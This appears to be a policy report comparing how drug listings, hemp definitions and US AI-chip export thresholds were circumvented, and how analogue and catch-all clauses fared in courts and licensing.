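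Their own figures give little support for named listing. The Netherlands banned the stimulant 4-FA in 2017, but past-year use among adults was 0.9 per cent in both 2016 and 2018. In Portugal, use of all new substances rose from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. In the Czech Republic, it fell from 1.2 per cent in 2015 to 0.2 per cent in 2018, but rose to 1.0 per cent in 2019. Use fell most in Ireland, from 3.5 per cent in 2010/11 to 0.8 per cent in 2014/15, after the government closed head shops and combined named listings with generic definitions.

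The case against generic definitions has timing problems. The study reports that poisonings and deaths rose in Poland under its generic law, which dates from August 2018. But the Polish death figures stop in 2016, and poisonings fell from 4,260 in 2018 to 2,362 in 2019. The study also says that use in Scotland never stopped rising, but it relies on the share of people who had ever tried the drugs. A ban cannot reduce that share quickly, because people who tried the drugs before the ban still count.

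Poland also shows that the timing of an evaluation can change its conclusion. In late 2010 the authorities closed the country's head shops, more than 1,200 of them according to Rychert. Recorded poisonings fell from 562 that year to 118 in 2011, then rose to 7,283 in 2015. The British review drew most of its data from the first two years of the ban, so it could have missed a similar reversal.

Neicun and colleagues acknowledge that their approach leaves out many other influences on drug use. With one or two measurements per country before a new law and one or two after, it could not have separated those influences from the law's effect even if it had included them.

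### Whether generic bans do more harm than good

The Home Office and Transform, a group that campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, drew opposite conclusions from the same British review. The Home Office wrote that most of the act's main aims appeared to have been achieved, while Transform's *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) described the review as an admission of "extensive failure".

van Amsterdam and colleagues go further and argue that generic and blanket bans do more harm than good. Such bans, in their view, move buyers from shops to dealers who also sell heroin and cocaine, make quality less predictable and bring in organised crime. They may discourage medical research as well. If a new drug does become dangerous and popular, the government can ban it by name. Some British evidence fits this account. Synthetic cannabinoids that inspectors' researchers bought in Manchester after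 the ban were up to 700 times stronger than those the shops had sold, though stronger versions were spreading in other countries too.

Most of these harms would also follow from named listing. Shops have to stop selling a drug whether the law names it or covers it by effect, and their customers can then turn to the same dealers. The Home Office notes that without the act, Britain would have listed many of the same substances, with heavier penalties. The harms specific to a wide ban are the loss of drugs that might have been fairly safe and of research that nobody starts. The evidence on research conflicts. The Home Office knew of no exempt activity that had suffered, while van Amsterdam and colleagues cite qualitative evidence that the threat of prosecution deters researchers.

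Defenders of the act reply that its purpose was to end open sale, and that it did. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Have legislative changes curbed use of ‘legal highs’?* describes closing the shops and websites as the main intention. In a March 2023 House of Lords debate on nitrous oxide, the minister cited the 332 retailers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Nitrous Oxide Debate* (2023). Ending open sale was an achievement if it kept untested drugs away from casual buyers, and the fall in use among young adults suggests it did.

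But the act had other aims. The ministry's list includes ending the cycle in which new variants replaced banned ones, reducing use among prisoners and homeless people, and reducing deaths. Burgess (2021), in *An Evaluation of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, argues that the government also meant to control hidden sales, since it made exporting an offence and its expert panel wanted to keep organised crime out of the market. By these aims, the act succeeded in curbing shop sales and probably casual use, but failed to reduce use in prisons. Its effect on deaths is unknown.

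### Approval before sale in New Zealand

After several rounds of listing, New Zealand tried to control new drugs without banning them all permanently. When it banned the stimulant BZP in 2008, manufacturers moved to other pills and synthetic cannabinoids. Temporary bans removed 33 compounds between 2011 and 2013, but the health ministry still estimated that 3,000 to 4,000 outlets were selling 200 to 300 products.

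New Zealand's Law Commission proposed reversing the burden of proof, and in July 2013 Parliament passed the Psychoactive Substances Act by 119 votes to one. A company could sell a product only after showing through toxicology and clinical trials that it posed a "low risk". Unapproved products were illegal, so inventing a new molecule no longer gave a seller any advantage. The ministry expected the tests to cost NZ$1–2 million per product, on top of a fee of NZ$175,000. Sales of synthetic cannabinoids alone were about NZ$140 million a year, so a successful product could have repaid the cost.

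The rules for testing were not ready when the act began, so the government let 47 products stay on sale in the meantime to avoid creating a black market. Forty of them were smoking mixtures with synthetic cannabinoids. None of the 47 had passed a safety test, but they qualified because they had been on the market for at least three months without significant reports of harm. The regulator later withdrew 11.

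Calls to the poisons centre about synthetic cannabinoids increased, though this may only be because the law now required every packet to carry the centre's phone number. Residents protested against the shops, and in May 2014 Parliament ended the interim sales.

It also banned the use of animal tests to support an application. The safety standards followed those for medicines, which companies normally test on animals before giving them to people, so applicants had to prove low risk without a kind of evidence that the standards assumed. Rychert considered several solutions, including waiting for better laboratory methods and submitting only human trials, but expected the ban to block the scheme unless politicians reached a new agreement. With the interim products gone and no workable way to approve others, New Zealand had something close to a blanket ban.

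## Case studies of products redesigned to fall outside an entry

Surveys and seizure counts show that sellers change products after a listing, but rarely which property they changed or why. Computer chips are easier to study because anyone can compare a manufacturer's specifications with the entry's wording. Cannabis products are a useful comparison because their sellers also changed the property the legal limit was based on while keeping what buyers wanted.

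### The A800 and the 2022 thresholds

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it would need a licence to sell its A100 and H100 data-centre chips to China. *Sale of top AI chips to be halted with China* (Showers, 2022) reports that the requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that reached set levels of both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed. Converge Digest, a networking news site, put those levels at roughly the A100's. Nvidia estimated that about $400 million of sales in the next quarter were at risk if it did not get licences in time or if customers did not want its "alternative product offerings".

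A public rule followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department's export control agency, added an entry for advanced chips that took effect two weeks later. The United States acted alone, since Russia could have vetoed a Wassenaar entry. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, not counting traffic to and from ordinary working memory.
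- Its processing performance was at least 4,800. This figure is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

The multiplication puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. A chip doing 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one doing 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The interconnect condition matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly have to exchange results.

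Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 312 by the bit length gives 4,992. Its interconnect runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. In early November 2022, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers a substitute, the A800.

| | Threshold | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing performance | 4,800 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Interconnect, gigabytes per second | 600 | 600 | 400 |
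| Licence needed for China | – | Yes | No |

Nvidia had changed very little. The A800 has eight links of 50 gigabytes per second each, four fewer than the A100. The company said production of the A800 had begun in the third quarter, so it must have started work on the chip before the October rule, probably using the thresholds it had learned in August.

The entry covered only chips that met both conditions, so a chip with a slow enough interconnect fell outside it, however powerful the chip was. In March 2023 Nvidia announced the H800, a version of the H100 with its interconnect cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Its processing performance was still about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. This was creative compliance of the kind McBarnet described, and Nvidia did it openly.

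The government took about a year to respond. It released a new rule on 17 October 2023, to take effect a month later, but on 23 October it told Nvidia that the licence requirement for its main data-centre chips applied immediately. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the old entry offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

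### The H20 and the 2023 formulas

The new rule dropped the interconnect condition, the one around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out. The rule relied on two calculated quantities instead:

Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can theoretically perform per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which manufacturers count as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and only the parts made with modern, non-planar transistors count towards its area.

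The Bureau of Industry and Security said it added the second formula, a density limit, because a buyer could otherwise have replaced one restricted chip with several smaller ones that were equally powerful together. It then set two levels of control for data-centre chips. Upper-level chips needed a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse for China. Exporters could ship lower-level chips to China if they notified the government and it raised no objection within 25 days.

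| Level of control | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |
| *The H20, for comparison* | *2,368* | *2.9* |

The A800's TPP was still 4,992, so it now needed a licence. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

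The H20 fits none of the four rows. Its TPP is 1.3 per cent too low for the third row, and its density is about 9 per cent too low for the fourth. The density is low because the die is as large as the H100's but delivers only a small fraction of the H100's processing performance. On a 400-square-millimetre die, the same performance would have given a density of 5.92 and put the chip in the upper level. A manufacturer willing to use more silicon than necessary could thus stay outside an entry meant to catch small, efficient chips.

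Nvidia did not have to weaken anything that the formulas left out:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Interconnect, gigabytes per second | 900 | 900 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 96 |

The chip's interconnect ran at full speed again because the rule no longer covered interconnect speed. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own working memory, was higher than the H100's. The 2022 entry had expressly excluded traffic to and from this memory, and the 2023 formulas did not include memory bandwidth.

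Memory bandwidth matters most when a finished model is answering questions. A language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the chip reads the model's parameters from memory for each token. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them about 57 times a second (4,000 ÷ 70) and an H100 about 48 times. The H20 can therefore produce text slightly faster for a single user, although it has only 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance. The H100 is faster with many users at once, because each reading of the parameters is shared among them and calculation becomes the bottleneck.

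Nvidia adjusted its best gaming card as well. The rule exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800. The RTX 4090 scored about 5,285. Ten weeks after the rule came out, Nvidia introduced a version for China, the RTX 4090D, which scored about 4,710, 2 per cent below the threshold. Sallee and Slemrod found a similar pattern in cars that fell just on the low-tax side of a step.

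Press reports described the H20 in November 2023, within a month of the new rule, and Chinese customers could order it by about February 2024.

### The H20 licence and the chip controls up to December 2026

The government began to control memory in December 2024, when it added high-bandwidth memory, the kind used in AI chips, to the chip entry. But the addition did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so the H20 stayed legal to export.

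On 9 April 2025, about 14 months after the H20 went on sale, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. The requirement came in a letter instead of a new entry, and it also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales that quarter before the requirement took effect, about a tenth of the quarter's revenue. The company could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

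The restriction soon loosened. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government would grant licences, but by late October licensed H20 sales had brought in only about $50 million, according to Game Industry Library's summary of a company filing. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that on 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* describes the H200 as six times as powerful as the H20.

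In a rule of 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved chips from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review if their TPP was below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule took account of memory bandwidth, which the 2023 formulas had missed, but only to decide which listed chips qualified for more lenient review. The TPP limit is just above the score of AMD's MI325X, about 20,900, much as the 2022 thresholds had been based on the A100's specifications.

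Few chips arrived at first, partly because the Chinese government also restricted them. Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, even though more Chinese buyers had American licences. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s under Chinese import licences in August, and that each had to keep most of its allowance outside mainland China.

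Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive did not say why or for how long (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that China had already been refusing most deliveries, and cites a Georgetown researcher's view that Beijing wanted to build demand for Chinese chips. Nvidia also left China's data centres out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

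Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting computing power abroad instead of importing chips. In October 2023, the bureau wrote that Chinese companies were using data centres outside China and asked the public how to respond. A rule on such remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, more than three years later.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule adds together data centres that share work through a network, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading linked chips over several buildings. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception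 for American-owned buyers. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

### Hemp in the United States

In December 2018, the US Congress exempted hemp from the federal ban on cannabis. It defined hemp as any cannabis plant, or anything derived from one, with no more than 0.3 per cent delta-9 THC by dry weight. Delta-9 THC is the main intoxicating compound in cannabis. Two botanists had proposed the 0.3 per cent figure in 1976 to classify plants, not as a safe dose.

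Congress wanted to help farmers who grew hemp for fibre, seeds and cannabidiol (CBD), a non-intoxicating compound. Manufacturers found at least three ways to sell intoxicating products that still met the legal definition of hemp.

Manufacturers switched from delta-9 THC to delta-8 THC, which has the same atoms but one double bond in a different place. Delta-8 is also intoxicating, though users generally find it weaker. The plant contains very little of it, so manufacturers make it from CBD, which became cheap after farmers planted too much hemp. Delta-8 products spread across the United States in 2020. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that the wording of the federal definition of hemp covered them, and that it was up to Congress to correct any mistake.

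Sellers also relied on the chemical change that occurs when a customer lights the product. Most of the THC in raw cannabis is present as THCA, an acid that loses about 12 per cent of its weight when heat turns it into delta-9 THC. Flower with 0.2 per cent delta-9 THC and 20 per cent THCA is below the limit when sold, but smoking it can release delta-9 THC equal to 0.2 + 0.877 × 20 = 17.7 per cent of the flower's weight. Federal crop tests count THCA, but sellers argued that the definition did not.

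The simplest method was to make the product heavier. A limit of 0.3 per cent allows 15 milligrams of delta-9 THC in a five-gram sweet, while many states with legal cannabis treat 5 or 10 milligrams as one serving. If the limit applies to the full weight of a 355-gram drink, it allows more than 1,000 milligrams.

Delta-8 reached teenagers, whom Congress had not had in mind. In the 2023 Monitoring the Future survey, about 11 per cent of American 12th-graders said they had used it in the past year. Many states passed bans or age limits from 2021 onwards, but the federal definition stayed the same.

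Congress replaced the definition of hemp in a spending act signed on 12 November 2025. The new definition counts all forms of THC, including THCA. It excludes cannabinoids (the family of compounds that includes THC and CBD) that the plant cannot produce or that were made outside it. It also limits a finished product to 0.4 milligrams per container of THC and other cannabinoids with similar effects. These changes address THCA flower, delta-8 made from CBD, and strong sweets and drinks, respectively.

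The limit per container also affects products that people don't generally buy to get high. A 30-gram bottle of CBD oil with 0.1 per cent THC holds 30 milligrams, 75 times the new maximum. The act gave the industry a year to adapt, with the new definition due to take effect on 12 November 2026. Within months of the act's passage, members of Congress had introduced bills to repeal or postpone the definition.

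### HHC and its successors in Europe

European sellers had less to gain from delta-8, because the UN's 1971 convention already listed it along with several other forms of THC. They turned to hexahydrocannabinol (HHC), which has extra hydrogen in place of THC's double bond and was on no UN list. Chemists call HHC a semi-synthetic cannabinoid because manufacturers usually make it from hemp-derived CBD. It was the first semi-synthetic cannabinoid to reach a wide market in Europe, but only one of several such products in the United States, where delta-8 was available. This difference suggests that the nearest unlisted substitute depends on the list as well as the chemistry.

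Danish authorities first identified HHC in the EU in May 2022. Shops and websites in many countries were soon selling it in vapes, sweets and treated hemp flower. France banned HHC and two close relatives in June 2023. Sellers then offered other semi-synthetic cannabinoids, and a year later France adopted a generic definition based on a ring structure that many of them share. The UN commission voted to list HHC in March 2025, almost three years after Danish authorities identified it.

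Other semi-synthetic cannabinoids kept appearing after the UN vote, but the trend began before it. Several of HHC's successors were on sale in Europe by 2023. National bans may have been the cause, but this is as uncertain as it is for the nitazenes and orphines.

Some sellers have also moved to unlisted precursors, the starting materials that others can turn into a finished drug. This weakens the case for controlling a bottleneck in supply. CBD is an especially hard precursor to control because it has many lawful uses.

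### Redesign and repair times

In the table, the redesign time runs from the publication of an entry to the sale of a product that avoids it. The repair time runs from that sale to the date the government restricted the product.

| Product | What the entry measured | What buyers valued | Redesign | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Processing performance and interconnect speed together | Speed in training AI models | 1 month | 11 months |
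| H20 | Processing performance, and performance per area | Speed in running finished models | 3–4 months | 14 months |
| Delta-8 THC | Concentration of delta-9 THC | Intoxication | 1–2 years | 5 years to the new act, 6 to its effective date |
| HHC | Whether the UN had listed that molecule | Intoxication | Not comparable, as the list dates from 1971 | 2 years 10 months to the UN vote |

The chip times are short because Nvidia sold existing silicon with some links or processing units switched off instead of designing new chips, which usually takes years. Its redesign costs were therefore low compared with billions of dollars in sales. The figure for the A800 is also too low, because the August letter had given Nvidia six weeks' notice of the thresholds. Delta-8 took longer partly because the 2018 act had opened a market instead of closing one, and manufacturers had little reason to convert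 CBD until its price fell.

How long each repair took seems to have depended on who had the power to make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security could change its rules without a vote in Congress or prior public comment, and it did so within about a year. The hemp definition was in a statute, so only Congress could change it. This fits Pistor and Xu's argument for giving regulators the power to extend a law in fast-moving markets. But the speed also made H20 policy less stable, as the government restricted the chip in April 2025 and promised licences for it three months later.

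In all four cases, the fix was a new measure or a new item on the list. Changing the original number would not have worked well. If the government had cut the interconnect threshold from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, Nvidia could have disabled one more link on the A800. Hemp sellers could have met a limit of 0.1 per cent delta-9 THC by selling more delta-8.

These cases are well known because circumvention happened, so they cannot show how common it is. Case studies rarely cover entries that worked as intended or redesigns that companies considered and abandoned. An unbiased study would need to sample thresholds, for example from the Wassenaar list, and check for products just below each one. The times in the table also describe only sellers who succeeded, and others may have taken longer or given up.

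### How much the weaker chips achieved

A circumvented entry may still partly achieve its purpose if the redesigned product is worse. The chip controls are a good test of this because the government stated its aim, to limit China's ability to train advanced AI for military use, and because the loss of performance is measurable.

The slower interconnect on the A800 and H800 made them only slightly less useful. It makes no difference to a task that fits on one chip, and engineers can reduce its effect on larger tasks by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data or calculate while they wait. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which was competitive with leading American models of the time, on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15 per cent, to manage communication. Some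 of this would have been necessary on H100s too, so the loss due to the slower interconnect was probably smaller. The 2022 entry therefore hindered Chinese developers modestly but did not stop them from training advanced models on chips they had bought legally.

The H20 is better evidence that an entry can still work after a product is redesigned to avoid it. Matching the processing performance of one H100 takes almost seven H20s, plus the extra electricity, space and networking to run them. A company that wanted to train a large model on a fixed budget would have to train a smaller one or wait much longer.

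The 2023 rule was much less effective against running models, and running them became more important while the H20 was on sale. From late 2024, developers released "reasoning" models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer and also generate a lot of text during training. This made memory bandwidth more valuable, so the H20 became a better substitute without any change to the chip or the entry. Kane had described the same risk in banking, where new technology could make an old rule easier to get around.

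The overall effect is hard to judge from the quality of Chinese models, because their developers had other sources of computing power. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, perhaps in data centres abroad. Those chips are far stronger than the H20 and banned from export to China. If the report is right, these developers were not limited to what they could build with the weaker legal chips. The controls may also have helped Chinese chipmakers find customers, as Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang long argued, according to Fortune (2025). Huang had a commercial interest in that argument, but China's refusal of most H200s in 2026 is consistent with it.

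## Court and licensing records on catch-all clauses

In those cases, each repair came months or years after the redesigned product went on sale. Legislators write catch-all clauses to avoid that wait. Court and licensing records give some idea of how well this works under the American analogue clause, Britain's blanket ban, and export rules based on end use or end user.

### What American prosecutors have to prove

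In the early 1980s, chemists were making small changes to listed drugs and selling the results legally. The US Congress responded in October 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, usually called the Federal Analogue Act. Under it, courts treat an unlisted drug as a Schedule I substance if prosecutors prove three things:

- Its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
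- Its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to that of such a drug, or greater. It is also enough if the defendant claimed or intended that it would be.
- The defendant intended it for human consumption.

The statute joins structure and effect with "or", so it does not clearly require both. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado explained that a similar effect could not be enough, because concentrated caffeine and alcohol would then be analogues, as would powdered sugar sold as cocaine. An earlier House bill had said "and", but Congress dropped the word without explanation. Most courts have since required both elements, according to *USA v. Galecki* (2023), a Ninth Circuit appeals ruling on two sellers of Spice.

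The same ruling shows why labelling packets "not for human consumption" is weak protection if the rest of the business makes sense only when customers smoke the product. The sellers owned Zencense, a company with about 140 employees that called its smoking mixtures potpourri. Prosecutors showed that the product cost more than 90 times as much as real potpourri. The sales script told staff to ask shops whether they sold pipes and to end the call if they did not. A former employee testified that the owners would have fired anyone who spoke of "flavors" instead of aromas.

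### Vagueness and knowledge

The drug in *Forbes* was alpha-ethyltryptamine (AET). Upjohn had sold it as an antidepressant around 1960 but soon withdrew it because of toxic side effects. No schedule listed it, and anyone could still order it from two chemical manufacturers. Prosecutors argued that it was an analogue of DMT and DET, two listed hallucinogens.

The government's own chemists disagreed about whether AET was similar in structure to DMT and DET. One from the DEA thought it was, because all three drugs belong to the tryptamine family. Another concluded that it was not, because the nitrogen atom on the side chain has two extra carbon groups in DMT and DET but none in AET. An assistant US attorney had already declined to prosecute one of the defendants over AET because of this disagreement, and the defendant had obtained the documents. The judge dismissed the case, holding that the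 act was unconstitutionally vague as applied to AET because nobody could have worked out in advance whether selling it was a crime. The ruling left the act in force for other drugs.

The DEA then moved to list AET by name. In a 1993 notice reprinted by Erowid, a drug information website, it described AET as an imminent hazard to public safety. Once listed, AET could serve as the standard for comparison. In *United States v. Klecker* (2002), a federal case in Virginia, prosecutors used it that way in a charge over AMT, which has one fewer carbon atom. The judge rejected the claim that the act was vague as applied to AMT, according to the opinion on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Other courts have also declined to follow *Forbes*, which depended on unusually clear evidence of disagreement within the government.

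The court in *Forbes* assumed that a seller could be guilty without knowing that a drug resembled a listed one. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had supplied a Virginia video store with stimulant powders known as "bath salts", and the appeals court had required proof only that he meant people to consume them.

The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also prove knowledge in one of two ways. They can show that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, either by listing or under the Analogue Act, even if the defendant did not know what it was. Or they can show that the defendant knew the features that make it an analogue, even if the defendant had never heard of the act. The court rejected the government's argument that it was enough to know the substance was illegal under some law. It sent the case back for the appeals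 court to decide whether the faulty jury instructions had affected the verdict.

The knowledge requirement protects people who sell an analogue by mistake, but it does not make similarity easier to judge. The Supreme Court observed that the stricter knowledge requirement McFadden wanted would not cure any indeterminacy in the similarity test. The requirement also makes shopkeepers harder to convict than chemists, because a shopkeeper can learn a drug's effects from customers but not its chemical structure. Later in 2015, in *United States v. Makkar*, another appeals court overturned the convictions of two shopkeepers because the trial judge had let jurors infer knowledge of a drug's structure from knowledge of its effect.

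### Different juries, different answers

The owners of Zencense were selling XLR-11, a synthetic cannabinoid, when federal agents raided their warehouse in July 2012. XLR-11 has the same core as JWH-018, but a small ring with four methyl groups replaces a much larger double ring, and its tail has an added fluorine atom. The prosecution's chemist thought these differences were minor. A former DEA chemist testified for the defence that they made the two structures substantially different, and had told the agency the same thing while working there.

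In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the owners' request for a Supreme Court hearing, Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024) point out that experts on both sides agreed there was no objective test of similarity. They also name chemists at six other universities who thought the structures were not similar. The lawyers were arguing for their clients, and the chemists are not a fair sample of the profession because their reports came from the defence in a related case. But the prosecution's expert conceded that reasonable chemists could disagree.

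The jury convicted the owners over XLR-11, and each received a 20-year sentence. It acquitted them over AM-2201, even though AM-2201 is much closer than XLR-11 to JWH-018, from which it differs only by a fluorine atom. In a separate trial in Texas, a jury acquitted a retailer of every Analogue Act charge over products from the owners' company. Juries do not give reasons, so these acquittals may reflect doubts about what the defendants knew rather than about chemistry.

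Officials from two US Attorney's Offices and three drug task forces described the same problem to GAO, saying they spent a lot of time and money on analogue cases with little certainty about the result. Each side brings its own chemists, and jurors have to choose between them. The effect of a new drug is also open to dispute, because researchers cannot ethically test it on people and have to extrapolate. Justice Department officials knew of one substance that counted as an analogue in two cases but not in a third.

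Such splits are likely even if most juries agree. If each jury has an 80 per cent chance of finding that a substance is an analogue, the chance that three juries all reach the same answer is 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, so they would split nearly half the time.

Some prosecutors' offices therefore avoid the Analogue Act when they can. If a seized mixture also contains a listed drug, they charge the defendant over that drug, which can mean a lighter sentence. Of 194 federal cases in the 2019 fiscal year that prosecutors recorded as involving a fentanyl analogue, at least 143 also involved another Schedule I drug. But most of these analogues already had their own listings, so the figures do not show how often prosecutors relied on the act. The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2024) notes that some synthetic drugs may not qualify as analogues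 because their effects are unpredictable or combine those of several drug types. These difficulties helped persuade Congress to ban fentanyl-related substances as a class. Brisson (2020), a law review article, recommends class bans for synthetic drugs more generally.

Sellers also cannot easily find out whether a substance counts as an analogue. According to Felman and colleagues, the government does not publish the names of the substances it considers analogues. In another case, the Ninth Circuit (2020) refused to order further disclosure of the DEA's internal decisions, partly because the jury has to decide whether a substance is an analogue from the expert testimony at trial. A public list would help sellers who want to obey the law, but it would also show chemists which molecules the agency had not yet considered.

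The appeals court upheld the Zencense drug convictions and rejected the argument that the act was vague as applied to XLR-11. Felman and colleagues say it did so by accepting a "significant core of common chemical structural features" as sufficient similarity, provided the effects are also similar. This brings the clause closer to a generic definition, but sellers still have no advance notice of which core counts.

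### What counts as psychoactive in Britain

Under Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act, prosecutors must prove that a substance has the effect on the central nervous system that the act describes, and that no exemption applies. Courts do not have to compare molecules. The ACMD warned in 2015 that the effect could still be hard to prove, because the only definitive evidence is human experience, which is usually not recorded. Laboratory tests can show that a drug activates a brain receptor, but not what a person would feel.

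The best-known disputes nevertheless concerned two substances that people had used for more than a century. Nitrous oxide, one of the two, makes users briefly euphoric, but hospitals also give it for pain, and the act exempts medicinal products. In August 2017 two Crown Court prosecutions collapsed because of this exemption. The government insisted that selling the gas for its psychoactive effects was still illegal.

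Later that year, in *R v Chapman*, the Court of Appeal agreed with the government and held that canisters intended for recreational use were not medicinal products, even though the same gas is a medicine in a hospital. A seller therefore cannot claim the exemption just because others use the gas medically.

The EU's Court of Justice had reasoned similarly in 2014, with the opposite result for prosecutors. German authorities had been using medicines law as an improvised catch-all against sellers of synthetic cannabinoids that the drug schedules did not yet cover. The court held that a product people take only to get high, and that does nothing for their health, is not a medicine. The ruling ended this use of medicines law, and Germany adopted its generic law two years later.

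Alkyl nitrites, or "poppers", widen blood vessels, which causes a short rush. They also relax muscles, and some gay men use them during sex for this reason. Ministers initially refused to exempt poppers. In March 2016 the ACMD advised that they fell outside the definition anyway, because they acted on blood vessels and affected the brain only indirectly. The government accepted this advice, and shops kept selling them.

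In *R v Rochester* (2018), a defendant in a nitrous oxide case tried to use the same distinction. The Court of Appeal held that the act covers indirect effects as well as direct ones. This undermined the reasoning that had kept poppers legal, although the case was not about them and Parliament had not changed the law. Ministers later asked the ACMD whether the act should explicitly exempt poppers.

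The government eventually listed nitrous oxide by name, making it a Class C drug in November 2023 against the ACMD's advice. Possessing it for its effects became a crime, and the maximum sentence for supply doubled to 14 years. The courts had already confirmed that the blanket ban covered recreational sales, but the ban mostly did not penalise users, and ministers wanted to punish them.

Burgess argues that the act conflicts with the principle that criminal law should be as certain as possible. The two disputes support this argument for old products with lawful uses, but there is much less doubt about a new synthetic cannabinoid that shops sell only for its effect. The knowledge requirement is also weaker than in *McFadden*. A supplier who doesn't know that a substance is psychoactive can still be guilty if they should have suspected it and either knew that someone was likely to take it for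 that effect or were reckless about whether this was likely.

### Export controls on unlisted items

Export catch-alls ask what a buyer will do with an item, not how closely it resembles a listed one. They spread in the early 1990s, after Iraq's weapons programmes turned out to have relied partly on ordinary industrial equipment. Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation requires a licence for an unlisted dual-use item if the authorities tell the exporter that it is or may be intended for any of these purposes:

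- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can carry them
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo
- parts for military goods that someone exported without permission

Exporters who know of such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. A member state may extend this duty to exporters who have grounds for suspicion. Article 5 applies similar rules to unlisted surveillance technology that buyers may use for repression or serious human rights abuses, so authorities can require a licence for new spyware before it is added to the Wassenaar list.

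A notice from one government does not automatically bind exporters elsewhere in the EU. The other member states receive the information and must consider it, but a buyer may still find a supplier in a country that has not acted.

American catch-all rules cover weapons programmes, some military uses and users, and some work on supercomputers and advanced chips. An exporter often needs a licence because of what it knows, even if the government has not notified it. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A company that ignores obvious warning signs therefore cannot rely on ignorance.

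Exporters have found this hard to apply, and regulators have responded in part with more lists. In April 2020 the Commerce Department widened its rule on military end users in China. Companies complained that they could not tell which Chinese firms counted, and in December the department named 58 Chinese and 45 Russian military end users. The list was not exhaustive, so exporters still had to check other buyers. McBarnet saw the same tendency in British accounting.

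The department also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence for some or all American goods, including many goods that are not on the control list. An update in December 2024 added 140 names. This list can lag too, because a listed company can buy through a new subsidiary. In September 2025 the department extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended this in November after a trade deal with China.

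### "Is informed" letters

The fastest American tool is a letter telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular item, destination or customer. Officials can even give the notice orally, if they confirm it in writing within two working days. The H20 licence requirement of April 2025 was one such letter. In several prominent cases, a letter came before a public measure:

| Subject | Letter | Public measure | Gap |
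|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker | September 2020 | Entity List, December 2020 | 12 weeks |
| Nvidia's A100 and H100 | August 2022 | New chip entry, October 2022 | 6 weeks |
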